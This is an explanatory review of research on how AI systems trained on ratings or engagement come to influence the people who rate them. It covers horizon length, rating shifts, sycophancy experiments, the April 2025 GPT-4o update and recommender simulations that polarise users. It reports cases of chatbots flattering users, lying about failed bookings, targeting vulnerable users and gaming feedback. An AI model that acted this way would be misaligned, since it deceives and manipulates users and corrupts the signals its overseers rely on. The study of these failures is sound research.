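Observational work gives some support for the narrowing, at least in what people are shown. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that a film recommender suggested a narrower set of films to its users over time, and that those who followed the suggestions had a positive experience. As with the viewer of political videos, measuring satisfaction at each step would not have revealed a problem.

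### Influence as a means and as a side effect

In the clickbait example, the system earns its 5 points from a reader who still trusts the feed, and it earns nothing from the reader's later disillusionment. Researchers disagree about whether such a system has an "incentive" to influence the reader.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the narrower notion of an instrumental control incentive, which requires a causal path from action to reward through the thing influenced. When the present self judges a single step, the action affects the person's next cognitive state, but that state does not affect the reward. The single-step system therefore has no instrumental control incentive to disillusion the reader, end Derek's ambition or radicalise the viewer. It does have an incentive to do all three under Carroll and colleagues' definition,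 because every best policy takes the person off their natural course.

Both descriptions of the system are accurate. The practical question is how much harm side effects do. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "stable" if actions that are not aimed at changing it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think independently while being pulled in many directions.

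If that is right, removing the instrumental incentive removes most of the danger. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to prove that something is stable, although one example of ordinary behaviour with bad results can disprove it. In the clickbait example, a reader's trust in a feed isn't stable. Carroll and colleagues argue that the same problem arises in many real domains, citing Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender. They chose their broader definition for this reason.

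The causal definition still helps designers decide how to fix a system. If influence is a means to reward, a designer can try to cut the causal path that runs through the person's preferences. With single-step clickbait that path doesn't exist, so the designer has to penalise the side effect, for example by including later rewards in the objective.

Over several steps, influencing a person can become a means to reward even if the reward never depends on their later preferences. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This outcome scores 0 under his original preferences, up from −1 at the start, but −5 under his anxious ones. Initial reward over two or more steps therefore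 favours frightening him. Over one step, all the assistant's options tie, because he starts drinking more only afterwards.

### What a short horizon does prevent

The water example shows one benefit of looking only one step ahead. If a strategy for influencing someone takes $N$ steps, an agent that trains over fewer than $N$ never completes it during training, so it cannot discover that the strategy increases reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender could discover clickbait at a horizon of one step but would need a longer horizon to discover how to make its users addicted.

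Other influence is possible early but increases reward only later. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one, the system cannot change the person at all. With a horizon of two it can, but it would score −20 instead of 2. At five steps influence still scores less than doing nothing, 4 against 5, so any horizon up to five removes the incentive. At six steps it scores more, 10 against 6.

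This protection can also prevent good influence that takes several steps. Teaching someone a difficult idea may require a confusing first lesson, which a single-step tutor would skip in favour of something more immediately satisfying. How well the protection works depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole conversation, the system can still be rewarded for a long campaign of persuasion, and if it is a single reply, the system can still be rewarded for flattery. Some training arrangements can also teach far-sighted behaviour to a system whose objective looks short-sighted.

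Sometimes no horizon is both short enough to prevent one kind of influence and long enough to prevent another. Under real-time reward, a system that always looks two steps ahead would leave natural Bob, the trusting reader and Derek alone. But if the reader took one step longer to become disillusioned, that system would show clickbait, because the loss of reward would fall just beyond its horizon. It would need to look three steps ahead to avoid this, which is far enough for it to start turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

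## When the rating comes after the influence

People rate a reply after reading it, and reading it may change their preferences. The reply can therefore influence its own rating, even when developers train the system on one reply at a time. This conflicts with the case for short horizons, which assumes that the person's state is already settled when the agent acts, so the action can't affect how they judge it.

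### One step, two possible judges

The single-step objective, as described so far, picks the action with the highest expected $R_{\theta_t}(t)$. If the rating comes afterwards, training favours the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_{t+1}}(t)\right]$$

The later state $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the action, so the action affects both what the person scores and who does the scoring. This is final reward with a horizon of one. It differs from the earlier objective by a single term:

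$$R_{\theta_{t+1}}(t) = R_{\theta_t}(t) + \underbrace{\left[R_{\theta_{t+1}}(t)-R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]}_{\text{rating shift}}$$

The rating shift is the amount by which a reply raises or lowers its own score by changing the reader.

Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot whether her short story is ready to send to a magazine. The chatbot can point out that the ending fails or call the story superb. The numbers are invented, and the "before" column shows how she would rate the two replies if someone accurately described both to her in advance.

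| Reply | Nadia before reading | Nadia after reading | Rating shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the ending | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Calls the story superb | 3 | 8 | +5 |

The earlier Nadia scores criticism 7 and praise 3, while the later Nadia scores praise 8 and criticism 5. The horizon is already one, so shortening it can't fix this. Using the later Nadia's scores also creates a causal path from the reply, through her state, to the reward. A single-step system therefore has an instrumental control incentive to change her, which it lacked when the earlier Nadia was the judge.

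The later rating is sometimes the better one. Suppose the chatbot tells Nadia that a train in her plot did not exist in 1910. She is sure of her research, so she would score this correction at 2 in advance, but she scores it at 9 once she has seen the old timetable. That shift is larger than the one flattery produced, and it comes from learning something true. An objective that ignored all rating shifts would give no credit for this one.

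A high rating may also involve no shift in preferences. If Nadia had wanted praise from the start, she might have scored it at 8 both before and after. A developer who sees only the final 8 can't tell whether her score started there or rose from 3.

### Which objective does human feedback train?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators usually compare complete replies. Carroll and colleagues list this procedure under two objectives, depending on what counts as a step.

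If a step is a whole conversational turn, each reply is one action and training rewards only that reply, which resembles the single-step objective. On this reading, Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the reward model learns $R_{\theta_0}$, the annotator's judgement before reading the reply, or $R_{\theta_1}$, the annotator's judgement afterwards.

If a step is a single token (a word fragment), a reply of 200 tokens has a horizon of 200. The annotator forms an opinion while reading and then judges the whole reply from state $\theta_{200}$, so this is a case of final reward. This interpretation assumes that every extra token can move the annotator, which Carroll and colleagues concede stretches the idea of preference change. It also assumes that annotators return to a common starting state before each reply, perhaps with the help of written guidelines. Side-by-side comparisons make that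 assumption somewhat less plausible, because someone who has just read a reply exposing a flaw is no longer in the starting state when they read a reply that hides it.

An annotator's preferences after reading a 200-token response are $\theta_{200}$ if each token counts as a timestep and $\theta_1$ if each turn does. Counting by turns protects against influence only if the feedback reflects $R_{\theta_0}$, the reward under the annotator's preferences before reading. Annotators rate after reading, so this requires that the response not change their standards. That is plausible for someone checking code against a set of tests, but much less so for someone deciding whether advice was wise. Calling the training "myopic" therefore doesn't settle whether it rewards influence.

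Both readings idealise the process. Real reward models combine the judgements of many people in many states, and Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect an unplanned mixture to balance them correctly.

The timing of feedback matters again in longer conversations. Carroll and colleagues match a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply to real-time reward, and a single rating at the end to final reward. Strictly, though, a rating given after each reply reflects $\theta_{t+1}$, the user's preferences after that reply has influenced them. If those later preferences determine the reward, influencing natural Bob yields more reward than not influencing him at every horizon, not only at horizons of three or more steps.

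### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on what a chatbot learns from ratings it can exploit. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations good and the bottom sixteenth bad, then trained the chatbot on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single good-or-bad labels instead of paired comparisons. They repeated the cycle with fresh conversations.

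| Task | Turns | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | 2 | Advice after which they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |

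The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The tasks produce high ratings in different ways. The users in the therapy task already wanted someone to approve of their plans, so the chatbot could please them without changing them. In the booking task, the chatbot's lie raises the rating by giving the user a false belief. A user who knew the booking had failed would not have approved of the message, but the user wants a ticket throughout. The advice task comes closest to lasting influence, because the chatbot changes what the user does and that experience changes later ratings. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper changes, such as changes in a user's preferences or values.

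They then made the therapy task more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. In this version, the background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent. In a follow-up, the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. In another, the chatbot started with identical information about both kinds of user, so it had to tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

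Two attempted remedies did less than the researchers expected:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy task this barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
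- **Filtering.** A second language model removed conversations that it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, and it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The simulation was limited because its booking tool consistently failed, risky choices turned out well more often than they would in life, and the raters were language models following prompts. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the problem worse. The experiment is good evidence that models trained on flawed ratings learn to find and exploit them, but it doesn't show how often real people give such ratings or whether a chatbot can change what they want.

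Evidence from real raters partly fills the first gap. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators into wrong verdicts on factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, since the model usually has no information about who will rate it, so it can use only tactics that work on people in general.

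*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, reports several problems with user feedback signals. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict those ratings came to favour flattery. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question but did reward the answer that followed, which pushed the system towards long answers instead of useful questions. The predicted ratings also depended too much on the mood of earlier turns. The developers did not train directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores for ranking sampled replies.

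### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

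OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. The ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI published no test that isolated their effect.

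The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. If a reply can raise its own rating, a trial that measures how much people liked the replies will count that rise as an improvement.

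The episode is good evidence that an agreeable model can please people even if its developers later judge it to be worse. It is much weaker evidence that the model changed anyone's preferences, because OpenAI reported that users approved of the model but didn't report measurements of their views before and after using it.

### Do agreeable models change people?

Several experiments have since measured what happens to users as well as how they rate the model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-4o told to treat their behaviour as justified or to one told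 to treat it as unjustified.

Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were in the conflict. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A further experiment, in which 804 people read about someone else's conflict, gave similar results.

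Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the replies must have caused these differences. The reply that leaves people surer of themselves also earns the higher rating. But the researchers compared an AI that takes the user's side with one that opposes it, and they measured these outcomes only after the conversation. The agreeable version may have made people more self-righteous, the critical one may have made them more contrite, or both. Random assignment also doesn't show that people gave higher ratings *because* their view of the conflict had changed, since they may just have enjoyed the agreement.

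Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured 200 people's opinions before and after they discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

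| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with accuracy-first (5-point scale) | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

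People were considerably less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, but there was no detectable difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions. Higher approval here is therefore not evidence of greater influence.

However, how often people change their opinions is a coarse measure. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one, though the evidence for an overall difference between the four versions was borderline. Fewer of them came away with a stronger opinion. Agreeable versions may therefore leave people surer of what they already thought, which a count of changed minds would miss. According to Naveed and Fain, an experiment by Rathje and colleagues similarly found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

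Neither Cheng and colleagues' live experiment nor Naveed and Fain's included people who had no conversation with an AI, so neither shows how views would have developed without one. A neutral AI is at least a fairer comparison than a hostile one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side, and gives both the same instructions about tone. Its main finding is that talking to people comes to feel harder and less rewarding over time. This is closer to a change in preferences than a new opinion about a quarrel or a policy is, because someone who finds human company less satisfying may start to want less of it.

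Most of the other measured changes are in beliefs, confidence and intentions. These are all part of the cognitive state $\theta$, so they count as influence in Carroll and colleagues' broad sense, but someone can become surer of being right without wanting anything new. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants described the sycophantic AI as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. Those people may have wanted honest advice throughout and wrongly believed they had received it. Kanwal and Tran's separation of beliefs from preferences is useful here, because correcting a false belief might lower the rating without changing what the person wants.

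### Reducing sycophancy when people reward it

Instructions alone can make a model less sycophantic. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time and the accuracy-first version 54.8%, where 50% would be neutral. The two versions did about equally well on general-knowledge questions asked without pressure. Other researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy with targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct adjustments to a model's internal activations.

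The improvement is hard to keep if users are less satisfied with the more accurate version, because further training on their ratings will tend to undo it. How strongly it does so depends on what users disliked. Naveed and Fain could not determine this because their instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree. If users objected mainly to the tone, a warmer model could disagree just as often without losing approval. There also seems to be a limit to how much flattery raises ratings, since neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

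Another approach is to change what raters know. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like sycophancy less if they see warnings in the interface or are trained to recognise it. This would target the false belief directly, though they propose it as something to test. A different option is to base the score on an overseer's approval of an action before it is taken, so that the action's effects can't change the overseer.

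Developers can also wait longer before asking for a rating. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting would catch the false booking, because the traveller eventually finds out that there is no ticket. It would help less with someone whom months of agreement have taught to enjoy agreement, because the system has had more time to change that person before the rating.

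## How looking further ahead can reward changing preferences

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction amounts to lengthening the horizon. With a longer horizon, a bad outcome can lower the reward for the action that caused it. But the system can also get reward from people whose preferences it has changed, and under real-time reward, their new preferences determine how much it gets.

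### Three effects of a longer horizon

Carroll and colleagues reconcile the conflicting advice about horizon length by separating three effects. The simplest is that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that plans 30 steps ahead can still do anything that takes three steps, so a longer horizon adds strategies without removing any.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone. It usually loses some because it could have spent those steps pleasing the person as they are. For natural Bob the loss is 110 points, and the system recovers it only if it plans at least three steps ahead.

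A longer horizon also includes delayed harms, so it discourages clickbait, but only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. A reader who gets hooked clicks more, so if the system is rewarded for clicks, hooking readers does not lower its reward at any horizon.

### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, real-time reward favours influence at every sufficiently long horizon. These cases are deterministic and have finitely many states and actions. The person has two possible cognitive states, $\theta_A$ at the start and $\theta_B$ after being influenced. Only one action, in one reachable situation, moves the person from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$, and nothing moves them back.

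The theorem compares long-run averages. Let

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(t)$$

be the average real-time reward per step from following policy $\pi$ forever, starting from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state of the world, $s_B$ its state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_A$ the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon>0$,

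$$\bar r(\pi,s_B,\theta_B)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_A}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_A)>\varepsilon$$

Real-time reward creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough and the system can satisfy a changed person better, by that person's own scores, than it could ever satisfy the original person by the original person's scores. A far-sighted system will then change the person.

To see why, consider a policy that goes straight to the situation where influence is possible, performs the influence action, and then follows $\pi$. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed number of points. The average loss over $h$ steps shrinks towards zero as $h$ grows, so the policy's long-run average reward from the start equals its long-run average after the influence. Its lead in total reward over any policy that never influences the person therefore exceeds $\varepsilon h$ once $h$ is large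 enough. Carroll and colleagues then argue that a finite problem has only finitely many such policies, so beyond some horizon the influencing policy earns more total reward than all of them.

That last step is slightly incomplete because the finite count covers only competing policies that always act the same way in the same situation. The best policy for a fixed horizon may also depend on how many steps remain, as when a feed saves clickbait for the end. The theorem still holds because, in a finite world without chance, adjusting to the number of remaining steps can add only a limited number of points, and a lead that grows in proportion to $h$ eventually exceeds that limit.

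Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because inaction returns him to his natural state. The system has to keep influencing him, but it earns 100 points for each step it does so, so the same reasoning applies.

The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be. Roughly, if influence first loses $C$ points and then gains $g$ points a step, it needs more than $C/g$ further steps to produce a net gain. Even a gain of 0.1 points a step would make up a loss of 110 points after 1,100 steps, which a feed serving 50 items a day would reach in about three weeks. The condition also does not distinguish good influence from bad, since it would hold for a teacher whose pupils come to enjoy books more than they had enjoyed anything before.

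Another of the paper's examples shows why the theorem requires a positive gap between the averages. Influencing the person earns 1 point at every step. Leaving them alone earns almost nothing at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Both options average 1 point per step in the long run, so the theorem does not apply. Influence is better at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one.

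Many real systems use a discount factor, $\gamma$, instead of a fixed horizon, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. With $\gamma=0$ this is the single-step objective, while with $\gamma=0.99$ the tenth step still counts for 91% of its value. For natural Bob, influence that continues forever is worth $-100+100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and inaction is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$, so influence is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.55. The threshold is higher if the initial penalty for influence is larger or the later rewards are smaller.

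### Influence that pays only for a while

Influence that becomes profitable at one horizon can become unprofitable again at a longer one. In the example where influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, it overtakes inaction at six steps. But the reward keeps falling, and the first choice commits the system for the whole interaction. For any horizon of at least two steps, influence earns

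$$-20+\sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t)=-\frac{H^2}{2}+\frac{23H}{2}-41$$

while inaction earns $H$.

| Horizon | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | −11 |

Subtracting $H$ from the formula gives influence's lead, which is positive between about 5.2 and 15.8. Influence is therefore possible but unprofitable from two to five steps, optimal from six to 15, and unprofitable again from 16 onwards. (One table in the paper prints rewards a point lower, which would narrow the profitable range to seven to 12 steps, but the paper's own calculation uses the numbers here.)

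A game that excites players at first and later bores them might follow this pattern. A developer who tested for the incentive only at horizons of 4 and 20 steps would not find it, even though influence has its largest lead, 14 points, at 10 steps. Testing a short horizon and a long one therefore doesn't show that the horizons between them are safe.

### Higher totals that neither self wants

When real-time reward favours influence that both selves reject, a longer horizon increases the reward advantage of influence over inaction. The person in the earlier example scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in state A, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in state B. Influence puts them in B for the next step, and inaction in A.

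Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50. The best policy under real-time reward influences the person nine times and stops at the last step, when no later reward depends on keeping them in B. The person is in A for the first step, which scores 0, and in B for the other nine:

$$0+8\times20+25=185$$

| Whose scores count | Always inaction | Influence nine times, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each step | 50 | 185 |
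| The person in state A, for all ten steps | 50 | 5 |
| The person in state B, for all ten steps | 250 | 205 |

Influence makes the ten steps 45 points worse by either self's own scores. Constant inaction is best for both selves, so this case is not normatively ambiguous. Real-time reward still favours influence at every horizon of two or more steps. A single-step system would do nothing in either state.

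Many reward-learning methods infer scores from choices between options. Choices made within one state reveal only the 5-point difference, not the 20 points that B adds to both actions. Subtracting those 20 points would not change any of the choices, but real-time reward would then favour inaction.

Clicks and viewing time measure a level as well as a difference, but the level they measure is engagement. A person in state B could watch more of everything because they find it hard to put the phone down.

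### Should whoever lives a moment be its judge?

Defenders of real-time reward can reply that later selves have to live with the result. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Bykvist, who holds that when a decision could change our preferences, we should consider how the people we could become would evaluate the worlds they live in.

The extra 20 points may also be a real benefit. Suppose a man always finds an evening run 5 points less pleasant than an evening on the sofa, but enjoys everything 20 points more while he is fit. If we add up ten evenings using only the scores he gives when unfit, or only those he gives when fit, the total is highest if he never runs. That seems wrong, because neither total includes the benefit of being fit.

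Whether this defence works depends on what the scores mean. If they measure how pleasant each evening is, they leave out what the man thinks of becoming fit, and real-time reward captures something that the other totals miss. If they measure what he wants the system to do, all things considered, he has already taken the benefit into account and still wants to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues think the scores should already reflect such comparisons, but they acknowledge that a reward function in their model can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Someone's scores for the system's actions therefore have to include their view of becoming a different person, and a method that learned those scores from momentary reactions would probably miss it.

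Even if the scores measure enjoyment and share a scale, some philosophers reject adding them up. Griffin criticised the "totting-up model" of well-being, and Rosati describes the view that the storyline of a life contributes to well-being in its own right.

Carroll and colleagues also object that Bykvist's approach assumes we can trust the judgements of future selves. This assumption is reasonable when people change on their own or with help they wanted, but much less so when the system is rewarded for producing whichever self gives the highest scores. A designer can still consider how people's lives later feel to them, but has good reason not to let a system maximise that total by any means available.

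### Recommenders that learn to change their users

Simulations show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this kind of influence by itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained the same recommender with two discount factors, 0 and 0.99. In their simulation, a user's preference and each item of content are directions on a circle. The closer an item's direction is to the user's, the more engagement it brings, up to 1 point. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers one of six mixes of content and the user picks an item. The user's preferences then tend to move towards those the feed seems likely to satisfy.

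The users started with preferences around 130 degrees. The researchers made them choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and even less randomly near 270. Less random choices match users' preferences more reliably, so moving preferences to 270 degrees raises engagement. When recommendations were random, preferences drifted mostly towards 80 degrees.

The researchers scored the content that users chose in three ways, on a scale from −10 to 10:

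| Preferences used to score the content | Single-step system | Long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement. Its content was about as good as content unrelated to users' tastes when judged by what they had wanted at the start, and slightly worse than unrelated content when judged by what they would have wanted after random recommendations.

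The single-step system also changed users' preferences. Its content scored 3.72 points lower by users' original preferences than by their current ones. The long-horizon system's gap was about twice as large, at 7.57 points. The two systems were otherwise trained the same way, so the horizon explains the larger gap in this simulation.

However, the researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulated users also have to pick something at every step and can't leave. The experiment shows that training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists in real feeds.

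The problem also appeared when the researchers trained a long-horizon system on an imperfect user model, learned from 7,500 recorded interactions of ten steps each. That system earned less engagement, 6.40 points, but its content scored even lower by users' original preferences, at −1.24.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a simulation that shows the strategy more clearly. Their recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has some probability of clicking on articles from each source. The recommender has no access to these probabilities, only to counts of how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked.

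In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing partisan users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a probability of 75%. They based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, though they simplified it heavily. They trained the recommender by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, then ran 10,000 test sessions with each of five simulated users.

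One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender shows left-wing and centrist articles, which reveals the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly shows right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicks. In the second half it mostly shows left-wing articles, which the user is now more likely to click. It does the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user can't be polarised in this model, and the recommender mostly shows them centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users whose profiles were not used in training.

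In the second quarter, the recommender gives up some expected clicks to get more later. At the original click rates, each right-wing article shown to this user loses 0.3 expected clicks, so eight of them lose 2.4. Raising the left-wing click rate from 40% to at most 75% then adds up to 0.35 expected clicks per article, or up to 5.25 over the last 15. A system with accurate information about the user's tastes that maximized only the next step's expected clicks would gain nothing by showing the right-wing articles.

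Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if, in some state, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations could not affect later preferences. This definition does not require specifying what "doing nothing" means for a feed. It also excludes side effects. A clickbait feed that optimizes only a single step would make the same choices whether or not they could affect later preferences, so it would not count as tampering, even though it changes its readers.

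The strategy of polarising users gained little in this experiment. A simple alternative earned similar totals by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to the source with the best results so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs still settled on polarising people. The alternative also benefits from some accidental polarisation, because about three of its ten random articles would come from a partisan user's opposing side. Its similar totals are therefore limited evidence that forbidding the strategy would reduce clicks only slightly. Kasirzadeh and Evans also did not compare the recommender with a single-step version trained in the same way, so the 2022 simulation is better evidence about the effect of the horizon.

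### Evidence from deployed systems

The main real-world case for a longer horizon is YouTube's successful test against clickbait. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk by M. Chen for this but give no figures. If success meant more engagement over the long run, it could have come from people trusting the recommendations more or from people forming a habit that was hard to break, and engagement alone can't show which. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether real long-horizon recommenders discover harmful strategies, and in 2024 they described most deployed recommenders as still optimising engagement one step at a time.

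Measuring preference shifts in a deployed system is hard because nobody observes preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method infers preferences from clicks, using an assumed rule for how people choose, and predicts how those preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. In the simulation, where the researchers could check the predictions against the true preferences, the method correctly ranked the long-horizon system below one trained with a penalty for preference shifts.

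But the method made the long-horizon system look much better than it was. The system's content scored −0.08 by users' original preferences, while the method estimated 1.28. The content scored −1.09 by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations, while the method estimated 2.05. A developer relying on these estimates would have known which system was worse, but not that it was showing people content they would otherwise have disliked.

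## When short-sighted training still teaches long-term influence

A recommender that optimises engagement one step at a time can still learn to change its users in ways that bring more clicks later. The one-step objective alone should not reward this, but in practice developers also keep the versions that perform best and retrain on data that earlier versions collected. Either can let later clicks shape the system.

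### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away people whose tastes are hard to guess. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be harmless or even the purpose of a system, as with a good collision alarm, which changes its own data because drivers brake when they hear it.

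They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance on the chosen measure. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner that, given unlimited capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" from one that would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its model is too small, it has too little data, or it is unlucky.

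A performance measure can create an incentive that the learning algorithm hides. If the recommender is measured on its accuracy over a month, it has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, because that would raise its accuracy. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm adjusts each prediction using only that prediction's own error, because such an algorithm can't learn to drive readers away. A developer who then changes the algorithm may reveal the incentive by accident, even if the measure stays the same.

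Hiding an incentive to change people is different from giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, because they don't want a system to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments. Hiding the incentive does not produce reward lock-in by design, but it doesn't rule out side effects.

### Two small tests

In a realistic system, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

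One test asks the learner to predict two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for each. B always has a variance of 1. A normally has variance $\sigma^2$, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero at the next step. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets. Its formal definition and plotted results match the version here.)

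The score is the squared error, which averages $1+\sigma^2$ per step when both predictions are zero. Always predicting just over 0.5 for B gives an average of about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on B and removes the error on A. The dishonest prediction therefore has a lower long-run error whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't converge to it, because the variance of A is already fixed at each step and the only way to reduce the current error on B is to move that prediction back towards zero.

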